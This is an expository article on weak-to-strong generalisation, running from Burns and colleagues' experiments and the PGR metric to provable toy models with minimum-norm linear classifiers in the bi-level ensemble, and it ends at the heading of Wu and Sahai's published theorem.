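# Provable toy models of weak-to-strong generalisation in overparameterised linear classifiers

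## Background: training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a machine-learning model, the student, trains on the predictions of a less accurate model, the teacher, and becomes more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's predictions on new inputs, including its mistakes, are called weak labels. The student is considered the stronger model because it would be more accurate than the teacher if both trained on correct labels.

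The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the problem of supervising very capable systems. Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their outputs. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code. No one could yet test how people would supervise systems far more capable than themselves, so Burns and colleagues ran an analogous experiment in which a small language model took the place of the human and a large one took the place of the superhuman system.

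### The original experiments

The design needs three models for every task. A small pretrained model, fine-tuned (that is, trained further) on true labels, becomes the teacher. A large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the teacher's predictions for examples that the teacher has not seen, becomes the student. The same large model fine-tuned on true labels serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

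PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well with weak labels as with true ones. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% test accuracy, as the teacher. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a network that had learned to represent images without labels. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on true ones, so PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. With a larger DINO network, the student reached 64.2% on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% on true ones, so PGR = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. The larger student is more accurate but has a lower PGR, because the larger network raised accuracy less with AlexNet's labels than with true ones.

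PGR also takes the teacher's performance as its zero point, not that of the large model before fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore does not prove that the student learned anything from the weak labels. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students almost always outperformed their teachers. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak teachers, rose with both teacher and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, however, it fell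 as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred), where PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

These figures are for plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues raised some of them by changing the training method, though no change worked on every task. For the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where these contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it helped to train intermediate models, each labelling data for the next size up.

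Preference data have remained difficult for standard methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem. However, when the researchers applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production-scale model, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

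### What the effect is not

In ordinary knowledge distillation, by contrast, a large, accurate teacher labels data for a small student. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's output probabilities. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be a complete success in distillation but a complete failure in weak-to-strong training, where the student is meant to outperform the teacher.

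A large literature deals with learning from noisy labels, but a weak teacher's labels are harder to improve on than labels with independent errors. Suppose that 70% of labels are right and the wrong ones fall at random. A learner that takes the majority label of 101 inputs from the same class will be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. A teacher's mistakes do not average out like this because they depend on the input. The teacher makes the same mistake on similar inputs, so a student that pools them finds a consistent but false pattern.

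To test this difference directly, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one of their models' internal representations of science questions. The teacher received only the first *k* numbers of each representation and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce any such teacher exactly. The student did not substantially improve on the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right. When they instead placed the same proportion of errors at random, the student's accuracy rose well above that of its labels. The outcome therefore depends on both the accuracy of the weak labels and whether the student can represent their errors.

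Easy-to-hard generalisation is more closely related. The model is trained on easy cases and tested on hard ones, but its training labels are correct, whereas some of a weak teacher's labels are wrong. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) fitted open language models of up to 70 billion parameters to easy data, such as school-level science questions, and tested them on harder data, such as college-level ones. Relative to performance with no training examples, easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. Later results are less uniform. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites work in which the hardest examples yield the largest gains and easy ones yield very little.

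### The puzzle

Training pushes the student to agree with the teacher. A student that can represent the teacher's rule exactly can reach full agreement, and its accuracy then equals the teacher's. Burns and colleagues note that with infinitely many weak labels, plain fitting should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This argument does not explain why students outperform their teachers.

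Their informal answer is that the large model already has a good representation of the task from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to point to it. This is plausible, and the AlexNet case gives it some support, since DINO was pretrained without classification labels. But it is not yet an explanation, because the large model might also have a good representation of the labels the teacher would give, and the argument doesn't show why the true answer would be easier to find.

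The experiments show signs of imitation. On the reward-modelling task, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy rose and then dropped well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked, a point that could be identified only with true labels, improved PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and by 15 on the language tasks. Yet larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, though they had more capacity to copy them. When Burns and colleagues included the teacher's answer in the question, which made copying trivial, average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

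Too many things vary at once in such experiments to identify why the student outperforms its teacher. The student has better representations and more parameters than the teacher, it learns from a finite number of labels, and its training is stopped at some point. Theorists have proposed nearly all of these as the source of its advantage. They therefore study toy models, which are artificial learning problems simple enough that one can write down the trained student, calculate its error, and see the effect of changing or removing a single ingredient. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), for example, gives its teacher the best possible training, so that the teacher's errors come only from its limited capacity, and then stops the student early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and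 Najafi (2026) instead train both models to convergence without explicit regularisation, so early stopping cannot explain any gain that remains.

A toy model can prove that an effect is possible and show what it requires, but claiming that the same mechanism operates inside GPT-4 needs further evidence.

### Linear classifiers on fixed features

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) use a toy model in which the teacher and student are both linear classifiers on fixed features. To keep the problem hard, they require that the student be able to represent the teacher fully, which excludes the easy case of random label noise. They also let the teacher's accuracy fall towards that of a coin toss as the amount of data grows, and still aim for the student's error to go to zero.

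Features are the numbers by which a model represents an input. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products; the sum is the score, and its sign, plus or minus, is the predicted class. Only the weights change in training. This leaves out a great deal of what a neural network does, but there are two reasons for thinking that it keeps something relevant. Researchers often do train linear classifiers on the internal activations of a frozen network, and the DINO student above is a case of it. There is also an approximation for full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the network's parameters only slightly, from θ₀ to θ, the output for an input *x* is close to

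output(*x*, θ₀) + ∇output(*x*, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

which is linear in the change θ − θ₀. The gradient ∇output(*x*, θ₀) plays the part of the features, and pretraining has already settled it. On this picture a weak model and a strong model differ in the features that pretraining left them with.

Burns and colleagues repeated part of their study with linear classifiers on frozen models and found the same qualitative trends as with full fine-tuning. But on true labels the linear classifiers averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on weak labels first and then fitted a linear classifier to true labels, it reached 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore improved the features, an effect that a model with fixed features cannot capture.

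A classifier is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples. Write *d* for the number of features, *m* for the number of the student's examples, X for the table with one example per row, *y* for the column of labels (+1 or −1) and *f* for the weights. Fitting every label exactly means Xf = y, which is *m* equations in *d* unknowns. With *d* larger than *m* and no redundant examples there are infinitely many solutions. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one of smallest Euclidean length:

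f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The shortest solution has no part at right angles to all the training inputs, because such a part would add length without changing any training score. It must therefore be a weighted sum of the training inputs, f = Xᵀa for some list of coefficients *a*. Substituting this into Xf = y gives XXᵀa = y, and solving for *a* gives the formula. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same solution if it starts from zero weights, because each step adds only a combination of the training inputs. Starting from zero also means that the student has learned nothing before training, so the difficulty with PGR on the chess puzzles cannot arise.

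Take two examples with three features, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), both labelled +1. Then XXᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the coefficients *a* come out as 1/9 and 1/9, and

f = (4/9, 1/9, 1/9).

Both scores are 8/9 + 1/9 = 1, as required. The weights (0, 1, 1) also fit both labels, but their length is 1.41, compared with 0.47 for *f*. The two solutions agree on all the training data but put the new input (−2, 1, 1) in opposite classes, since the minimum-norm interpolator gives it a score of −2/3 and the other solution gives +2. The interpolator places most of its weight on the first feature because that feature is large and common to both examples, so a small weight on it changes both scores a lot. The relative size of the features thus biases the choice of solution, and pretraining can give a strong model a better bias than a weak one.

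A student trained by this rule reproduces all its weak labels, including the wrong ones, so it is exactly as accurate as the teacher on its training inputs and can outperform it only on new ones. Statisticians call it benign overfitting when a classifier fits wrong labels but still predicts well on new inputs. The formula shows why a student that copies the labels need not copy the teacher. Suppose for simplicity that the student receives the teacher's numerical scores instead of their signs, and let *w* be the teacher's weights, written in terms of the student's features. Then y = Xw, and the student's weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw, which is the projection of *w* onto the space spanned by the *m* training inputs. When *m* is less than *d*, the projection removes part of *w*. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that the remaining part can hold more of the teacher's signal than of its noise, or the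 reverse. Once the training inputs span all *d* dimensions, the projection removes nothing and the student's weights equal the teacher's.

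## How a linear classifier that fits every label can still generalise

Suppose a minimum-norm interpolator, which fits every training label exactly, is trained on *n* correctly labelled examples with *d* features, where *d* is much larger than *n*. The teacher in Wu and Sahai's model is trained this way, so calculating the interpolator's accuracy on new inputs gives the teacher's accuracy. With *m* in place of *n*, the same calculation gives the accuracy the student would reach with true labels.

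### From regression to classification

Statisticians long expected a model with zero training error to predict badly. Deep networks that fitted noisy data perfectly and still predicted well cast doubt on this, and theorists looked for the simplest model that did the same. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied minimum-norm regression, where the labels are numbers with noise added. Whether overfitting does harm depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over directions. For overfitting to be harmless, a few directions should have high variance and carry the signal, while a very large number of low-variance directions absorb the noise. In one of the paper's examples, the variances fall exponentially towards a small floor. Overfitting is benign if the number of directions grows faster than the number of training examples, *n*, and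 the total variance in the floor grows more slowly than *n*, though not exponentially more slowly.

*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) identifies a range of settings in which regression fails completely but classification error goes to zero as *n* grows. Classification can succeed there because it only needs the sign of the output to be right, while regression also needs the size. If training shrinks every score to a fortieth of its proper size, the predicted numbers are useless but the predicted classes don't change.

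### The bi-level ensemble

Muthukumar and colleagues proved this for an artificial family of inputs that they call the bi-level ensemble. The features are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and one of two variances. Three exponents fix everything else as a function of *n*:

- *d* = *n*^*p* is the number of features, with *p* > 1.
- *s* = *n*^*r* is the number of favoured features, with 0 ≤ *r* < 1.
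- *a* = *n*^(−*q*) is the share of the total variance that belongs to the favoured features, with 0 < *q* < *p* − *r*.

The total variance is *d*. Each favoured feature therefore has variance

λ_F = *ad*/*s* = *n*^(*p*−*q*−*r*),

and each unfavoured feature has variance (1 − *a*)*d*/(*d* − *s*), which is close to 1. The upper limit on *q* guarantees that favoured features really do have the higher variance. Since λ_F = *d*/*n*^(*q*+*r*), the sum *q* + *r* measures how weak the favouring is. Theorems about the ensemble hold *p*, *q* and *r* fixed and let *n* go to infinity.

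The true label is the sign of one favoured feature, *x*₁. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that this assumption loses no generality as long as the label depends only on favoured directions. Suppose the label is the sign of a weighted sum of fifty favoured features. Since these all have the same variance, one can rotate the coordinate axes until the weighted sum lies along a single axis without changing the distribution of the inputs. Rotation also preserves the length of a weight vector, so the minimum-norm interpolator makes the same predictions in both coordinate systems. The learner isn't given the axis that determines the label or told which features are favoured.

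### Deriving the accuracy

The interpolator is f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the awkward part is the inverse. The entries of XXᵀ are inner products between pairs of training inputs. An input's inner product with itself is close to *d*, the total variance, and two different inputs are nearly at right angles. Many small overlaps can still add up, so one has to look at the matrix as a whole. The unfavoured features contribute something close to *d* times the identity matrix, because there are far more of them than examples. The favoured features add a matrix with only *s* non-zero eigenvalues, each about λ_F·*n*. If λ_F·*n* is much smaller than *d*, which in exponents means *q* + *r* > 1, this addition is negligible. Then (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is close to the identity divided by *d*, and

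f ≈ Xᵀy/*d* = (1/*d*) · (*y*₁**x**₁ + *y*₂**x**₂ + … + *y*ₙ**x**ₙ),

where **x**ᵢ is the *i*-th training input. Up to scale, the classifier is an average of the training inputs, with the sign reversed for those labelled −1.

This shows how the classifier can fit every label without much damage to its predictions on new inputs. Its score on training input **x**ᵢ contains the term *y*ᵢ(**x**ᵢ·**x**ᵢ)/*d*, which is about *y*ᵢ. This term nearly reproduces the label by itself, and the exact inverse supplies the small remaining correction. The score on a new input has no such term. A new input overlaps only slightly with each training input, so memorising one example's label hardly affects predictions elsewhere. Whether the classifier predicts a new input well depends on how these many slight overlaps add up.

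**Survival** is the part of the score that follows the true signal. The weight on *x*₁ is the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ₁ over the training examples, divided by *d*. Because *y*ᵢ is the sign of *x*ᵢ₁, every term is positive. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so the sum is about 0.8·*n*·√λ_F. In a new input, *x*₁ has typical size √λ_F. Multiplying this by the weight gives a survival of about λ_F·*n*/*d*, ignoring the constant 0.8.

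**Contamination** is the typical size of the rest of the score, which has nothing to do with the label. For any other favoured feature, the *n* terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, leaving something of order √*n*·√λ_F. Its contribution to the score of a new input is of order λ_F·√*n*/*d*. There are about *s* such contributions, all independent, so together they have size λ_F·√(*ns*)/*d*. An unfavoured feature contributes only √*n*/*d*, but there are nearly *d* of them, and together they come to √(*n*/*d*). Independent contributions combine by their squares:

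contamination² ≈ λ_F²·*ns*/*d*² + *n*/*d*.

To turn these quantities into an accuracy, write the score of a new input as survival·U + contamination·V, where U and V are independent standard Gaussian variables and the true label is the sign of U. Draw (U, V) as a point in the plane. The true class changes at the line U = 0, and the predicted class changes at the line where the score is zero. The angle between the two lines is arctan(contamination/survival), and the classifier errs when the point falls between them. Since all directions in the plane are equally likely, the probability of error is this angle divided by π, and

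accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π)·arctan(survival/contamination).

Accuracy goes to 100% if the ratio grows without limit, and to 50% if the ratio goes to zero. Comparing survival with each source of contamination in turn gives

- √(*n*/*s*) = *n*^((1−*r*)/2) for the favoured features, and
- λ_F·√(*n*/*d*) = *n*^(τ/2) for the unfavoured ones, where τ = *p* + 1 − 2(*q* + *r*).

The number of examples *n* must be much larger than *s*, so that there are enough examples to tell which favoured direction carries the label. λ_F²·*n* must also be much larger than *d*, so that the signal stands out from the combined noise of the unfavoured features. The smaller of the ratios *n*/*s* and λ_F²·*n*/*d* sets the limit, so the requirement is min{1 − *r*, τ} > 0. The definition of the ensemble already sets *r* below 1, so with two classes and correct labels the requirement reduces to τ > 0. The 1 − *r* term still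 limits how fast accuracy improves, and it becomes an added restriction when the number of classes grows with *n*.

The proof has to deal with one complication that the sketch passes over. The labels depend on *x*₁, which is also part of XXᵀ, so the matrix and the labels are not independent. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, describe the standard remedy, which is to take *x*₁ out of the matrix, do the calculation with what is left, and put the feature back with an exact formula. With μ = λ_F·*n*/*d*, this gives a survival of about

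√(2/π) · μ/(1 + μ).

This agrees with the sketch when μ is small. When μ is large, survival levels off at √(2/π) but contamination still goes to zero, so classification succeeds too.

### Why regression fails first

For regression, let the label be the number *x*₁, scaled to have variance 1, in place of its sign. The factor √(2/π) then drops out of the survival, and the mean squared error is

(1 − survival)² + contamination².

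Low error requires survival close to 1, and therefore λ_F·*n* much larger than *d*. If survival goes to zero, the error goes to 1, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. Classification needs only the weaker condition on λ_F²·*n*. This leaves a wide gap, which Muthukumar and colleagues state in exponents and which one can also express through λ_F:

| Favoured variance λ_F | Exponents | Regression | Classification |
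|---|---|---|---|
| much larger than *d*/*n* | *q* + *r* < 1 | error goes to 0 | error goes to 0 |
| between √(*d*/*n*) and *d*/*n* | 1 < *q* + *r* < (*p* + 1)/2 | no better than predicting zero | error goes to 0 |
| much smaller than √(*d*/*n*) | *q* + *r* > (*p* + 1)/2 | no better than predicting zero | error goes to 1/2 |

With *p* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.5, for example, regression fails to generalise once *q* exceeds 0.5, but classification still generalises until *q* reaches 0.75. Muthukumar and colleagues simulated this case, and the errors moved towards the predicted limits as *n* grew.

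In the middle row, the unlabelled training inputs do not show which directions are favoured, because XXᵀ looks almost the same as it would if all features had equal variance. Principal component analysis, the usual method for finding high-variance directions, therefore fails. The favoured variance still affects what the interpolator learns, because it multiplies the signal once in the weight and again in the new input.

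The classifier generalises even though fitting the numbers +1 and −1 with a linear function is fitting the wrong model, since the sign of *x*₁ is not a linear function of *x*₁. According to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), such a mismatch generally rules out benign overfitting in regression, because the minimum-norm predictor does not approach the best linear one even when the variances are ideal. In classification, however, the mismatch only multiplies survival by the constant √(2/π), so the ratio still grows.

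Random label errors do little harm for the same reason. If a proportion ν of the labels is flipped, survival is also multiplied by 1 − 2ν, while contamination keeps the same order of magnitude. Flipping 20% of the labels, for example, reduces survival to 60% of its former value. The classifier fits all the wrong labels, yet its accuracy still goes to 100% under the same condition on τ, which is benign overfitting in the full sense. The argument requires the flips to be independent of the inputs, and a teacher's mistakes are not.

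### A worked case

If *p* = 2, *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8 and *n* = 10,000, there are 100 million features, of which about 1,585 are favoured, each with a variance of about 251. That variance lies between √(*d*/*n*) = 100 and *d*/*n* = 10,000, so classification should work and regression should not.

With all constants set to one, survival is 251 × 10,000 / 100,000,000, or about 0.025. The favoured and unfavoured features each contribute contamination of 0.010, because 1 − *r* and τ are both 0.2 here. With only one of these sources, the ratio of survival to contamination would be *n*^0.1, about 2.5, and accuracy would be 88%. With both, contamination is 0.014, so the ratio is about 1.8 and accuracy is about 84%. Including the factor √(2/π) lowers the ratio to 1.4 and accuracy to 80%. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, accuracy would be about 72%.

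A regression model trained on the numerical values of *x*₁ would have a mean squared error of about 0.95, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, but the sign of its output would be right 84% of the time.

The classifier gives every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1. The true signal typically accounts for about 0.02 of that, and nearly all the rest comes from the example's overlap with itself. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything, since it would also fit random labels perfectly.

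Error also approaches zero very slowly as the number of examples grows. Reaching 99% accuracy requires a ratio of about 32, which takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ examples with these exponents. A theorem that error goes to zero can therefore be true even if accuracy is modest at every realistic sample size.

Equation 4 in Wu and Sahai's weak-to-strong paper gives a different rate for this case. It puts the quantity inside the arctangent at the order of *n*^τ, whereas the derivation above gives *n*^(min{1−*r*, τ}/2). In the worked case, the printed exponent would give a ratio of 6.3 and an accuracy of 95%. The printed exponent is probably a slip, because the bounds on survival and contamination in the paper's appendix lead to the smaller one. The difference does not affect the threshold, since with *r* below 1 both exponents are positive exactly when τ is.

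### More features do not make a stronger model

It is tempting to equate the stronger model with the one that has more features. In the bi-level ensemble this can be exactly wrong. If λ_F, *s* and *n* stay fixed while unfavoured features are added, the ratio λ_F·√(*n*/*d*) falls and accuracy falls with it. The result is different if the favoured features keep their share *a* of the total variance, because λ_F then grows in proportion to *d*. Starting from the worked case, with the factor √(2/π) included, a tenfold increase in *d* has these effects:

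| Features | Favoured variance | Survival | Contamination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 251 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 80% |
| 1 billion, λ_F fixed | 251 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 67% |
| 1 billion, *a* fixed | 2,512 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 85% |

Muthukumar and colleagues describe overparameterisation as helpful to classification, and the last row shows the case they mean. They vary *p* with *q* fixed, so the favoured variance rises with the number of features. The gain is still limited, because extra unfavoured features do not reduce contamination from the other favoured ones.

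In the extreme case, no feature is favoured and every feature has variance 1. The ratio is then about √(*n*/*d*), and adding features always hurts. When Muthukumar and colleagues simulated this case, test error rose with *d* even as the normalised margin, a common measure of how confidently a classifier separates its training examples, improved. Generalisation bounds based on the margin therefore failed to track the error.

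In this setting, a stronger model is one whose features have more variance along the label's direction relative to all other directions. Better pretraining may produce such features, but a larger network does not necessarily have them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Practitioners usually train classifiers by minimising the logistic loss rather than squared error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the support vector machine, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that with enough overparameterisation every score is exactly 1, so the support vector machine is identical to the minimum-norm interpolator. An example's score could exceed 1 only through the influence of the other examples, which is too weak when the inputs are nearly at right angles. The proof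 requires *p* > 2 and *q* + *r* > 3/2, which the worked case does not satisfy, but the result seems to hold more widely. In a simulation with 529 examples, 12,167 features and *r* = 0.5, all the scores were equal to 1 from about *q* = 0.7 onwards, although *p* was only 1.5.

The two variance levels are mainly a convenience. Muthukumar and colleagues give bounds on survival and contamination for Gaussian features with any set of variances. The sketch above also extends easily if the unfavoured features have unequal variances λⱼ, as long as no single one is too large. XXᵀ is then close to the sum of the λⱼ times the identity, and the unfavoured contamination becomes √(*n*/R), where

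R = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

R acts as an effective number of unfavoured features. It equals their actual number when their variances are all equal and is smaller otherwise. In their multiclass paper, Wu and Sahai expect, but have not proved, that variances which decay as a power law would only change the effective degree of overparameterisation, and that moderate differences among the favoured features that do not define labels would only change constants.

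The assumption that features are Gaussian is harder to remove. Muthukumar and colleagues state that their results extend to independent features with other light-tailed distributions, but they leave the argument to a later note. They also say that the results do not cover kernel methods, where features can depend on one another in complicated ways, as they surely do in a trained network. Wu and Sahai cite several later studies in which Gaussian models correctly predict how features produced by nonlinear transformations behave, provided there is enough underlying randomness. This is encouraging for linear classifiers on frozen networks, but it does not guarantee that the theory holds for any particular network. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still describes the theory of linear classification as far less developed than that of minimum-norm regression.

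The assumption that the label depends only on favoured directions affects the result more visibly. Suppose that half of the variance of the true score comes from an unfavoured feature. The interpolator learns the favoured half and almost none of the other, because the unfavoured feature's lower variance suppresses it. The angle between the learned direction and the true one then approaches 45 degrees, so accuracy approaches 75% however large *n* becomes. Wu and Sahai acknowledge that real labels rarely align so neatly with the high-variance directions, and that the error should then move between two intermediate levels instead of jumping from chance to zero.

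## The theorem for a teacher close to random guessing

An interpolating classifier can learn from a signal that makes up only a few hundredths of each training score. Wu and Sahai's theorem covers the extreme case of a nearly random teacher, and gives the number of teacher labels the student needs for its accuracy to tend to 100%.

### Two sets of features for the same inputs

The teacher and student receive the same inputs but represent them with different features. Both sets of features follow the bi-level ensemble, with exponents (*p*, *q*, *r*) for the student and (*p*_weak, *q*_weak, *r*_weak) for the teacher. All six exponents are relative to *n*, the number of correctly labelled examples.

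The subset ensemble assumption links the teacher's representation to the student's. The teacher's favoured features are a subset of the student's favoured features, and its unfavoured features are a subset of the student's unfavoured ones, with each group rescaled by a constant factor. The feature *x*₁, whose sign is the true label, is among the favoured features of both models.

Suppose the student has six features with variances 100, 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A teacher might have the first, third and fourth, with the first divided by 5 so that its variance is only 4. The sign of the teacher's first feature is still the true label, so its features are enough to classify every example correctly. But *x*₁ stands out less from the other features, so a minimum-norm interpolator needs more examples to learn to use it.

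### The training procedure

Training has three steps.

1. The teacher fits *n* examples with correct labels, using its own features and minimum-norm interpolation.
2. The teacher computes a score for each of *m* = *n*^*u* fresh inputs, with *u* > 1. The sign of the score is the weak label.
3. The student fits the *m* weak labels, using its own features and minimum-norm interpolation.

The student never receives the *n* true labels. The second step needs fresh inputs because the teacher fits its own training labels exactly, so its predictions on its training inputs would be the true labels.

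Wu and Sahai note that the student could also train on the teacher's numerical scores, which would change only constants. If the scores have variance 1, this multiplies the signal by √(π/2), about 1.25, and leaves the noise unchanged. The student then needs about 36% fewer examples.

### Three requirements

Wu and Sahai count the procedure as weak-to-strong generalisation if it meets these requirements:

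- The teacher's error on new inputs tends to 1/2.
- The student can represent the teacher, meaning that some choice of the student's weights gives the teacher's score on every input.
- The student's error on new inputs tends to 0.

The requirement on representation excludes the easy case in which the teacher's mistakes cannot be predicted from the student's features, for example because the teacher's score is *x*₁ plus noise unrelated to those features. The student could not imitate such a teacher even with unlimited data.

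In the subset ensemble, the student can imitate the teacher by copying its weights, adjusting them for the rescaling, and giving zero weight to every feature the teacher lacks. In the six-feature example, a weight of 1 on the teacher's first feature becomes a weight of 1/5 on the student's version of that feature. If the student outperforms the teacher, it is therefore not because the student was unable to copy it.

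The requirement on the teacher applies in the limit as *n* grows. At any finite *n*, the teacher is still slightly better than random guessing, and the result depends on how slowly this advantage disappears compared with how fast the number of weak labels grows.

### How nearly random labels add up

Wu and Sahai's informal criterion is that the teacher's advantage over chance must exceed the order of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of inputs it labels. Labels chosen by coin toss would be right about half the time, and the fraction correct would have a standard deviation of 1/(2√*m*). For 160,000 inputs, that is about an eighth of a percentage point. A teacher that is right 55% of the time is about 40 standard deviations above chance, so its labels taken together contain plenty of information about the truth.

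That is enough to detect the signal if one already knows its direction. The student has to find it among *d* directions, and what this requires follows from the same calculation as for correct labels.

Scale the teacher's score on a new input to variance 1 and call it T. Let *z*₁ be *x*₁ scaled in the same way. Then

T = ρ·*z*₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·*e*,

where *e* stands for everything else in the teacher's score and is independent of *z*₁. The number ρ is the alignment of the weak labels, the correlation between the teacher's score and the score that defines the true label. The teacher's accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an alignment of 0 means chance and an alignment of 1 means perfect labels.

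As long as λ_F·*m* is much smaller than *d*, the student's weights are approximately the sum of its training inputs, each multiplied by its weak label, divided by *d*. The average product of a weak label and *z*₁ is √(2/π)·ρ, where correct labels would give √(2/π). Each label thus carries a trace of the truth, reduced by the factor ρ, and the traces all have the same sign. They add up to a survival of

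√(2/π) · ρ · λ_F·*m*/*d*.

(Wu and Sahai's appendix has (2/π)^(3/2)·arcsin ρ in place of √(2/π)·ρ. Both expressions have the same order of magnitude, so the theorem does not depend on the difference.)

Contamination comes from two sources. One is sampling noise, the chance correlation between the labels and features that have nothing to do with them. It is the same as for correct labels, with *m* in place of *n*:

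λ_F²·*ms*/*d*² + *m*/*d*.

The other source of error is imitation, since weak labels also correlate with *e* and this correlation does not average out. But the interpolator reproduces each part of the teacher's score in proportion to the variance in its direction. The truth lies in a favoured direction, with variance λ_F, while most of the teacher's error lies in unfavoured directions, with variance about 1. The student's copy of this error is at most about *m*/*d* in size, compared with √(*m*/*d*) for the sampling noise, so it is negligible as long as *m* is far below *d*.

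The teacher's errors in favoured directions would be more dangerous, because the student magnifies them as much as the true signal, but they are small. All *n* labels moved the teacher's weight on *x*₁ in the same direction, while its weights on the other favoured features came only from chance correlations. The combined size of these errors relative to the true signal is √(*s*_weak/*n*), where *s*_weak = *n*^(*r*_weak) is the teacher's number of favoured features. This goes to zero as *n* grows when *r*_weak is below 1.

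Sampling noise is therefore all that counts, and apart from constants

(survival/contamination)² ≈ *m*ρ² / (*s* + *d*/λ_F²).

The student's accuracy tends to 100% if *m*ρ² is much larger than *s* and λ_F²·*m*ρ² is much larger than *d*. These are the same conditions as for training on correct labels, with *m*ρ² in place of the number of examples. A heuristic calculation in Wu and Sahai's appendix, for labels from a general direction, gives the same two conditions plus a third, that the teacher's favoured errors be small compared with its share of the truth.

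### The price of a weak label

Training on labels of alignment ρ therefore takes 1/ρ² times as many examples as training on correct labels. For small ρ, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the teacher's advantage over chance, so halving the advantage quadruples the number. The table also gives the number needed for labels with the same accuracy but random errors.

| Accuracy of the labels | Alignment ρ of a teacher this accurate | Weak labels needed per correct label | Randomly flipped labels needed per correct label |
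|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 41 | 100 |
| 51% | 0.03 | 1,014 | 2,500 |

The student learns more easily from the teacher's labels than from randomly flipped ones. The teacher's mistakes fall mainly on inputs where *x*₁ is close to zero, which contribute little to the student's weight on *x*₁, while random flips affect inputs with a large *x*₁ just as often as those near zero.

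Burns and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment with linear classifiers, where a teacher's errors did much more harm than random errors. The toy student does better only because it has far fewer labels (*m*) than features (*d*). It could represent the teacher's rule, but so few labels do not determine it.

The formula also shows when the student overtakes its teacher, which requires much less than an error of zero. The teacher's own squared ratio of survival to contamination is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). The student's, with the constant restored, is (2/π)·*m*ρ²/(*s* + *d*/λ_F²). Both contain ρ², which cancels, and for a teacher near chance the student is ahead once

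*m* > (π/2)·(*s* + *d*/λ_F²).

The number of examples a student needs to outperform a nearly random teacher depends very little on how bad the teacher is. The same number of correctly labelled examples would bring the student to 75% accuracy. A student with good enough features will therefore outperform the teacher quite early, though both may still be close to 50% accuracy.

### The published theorem

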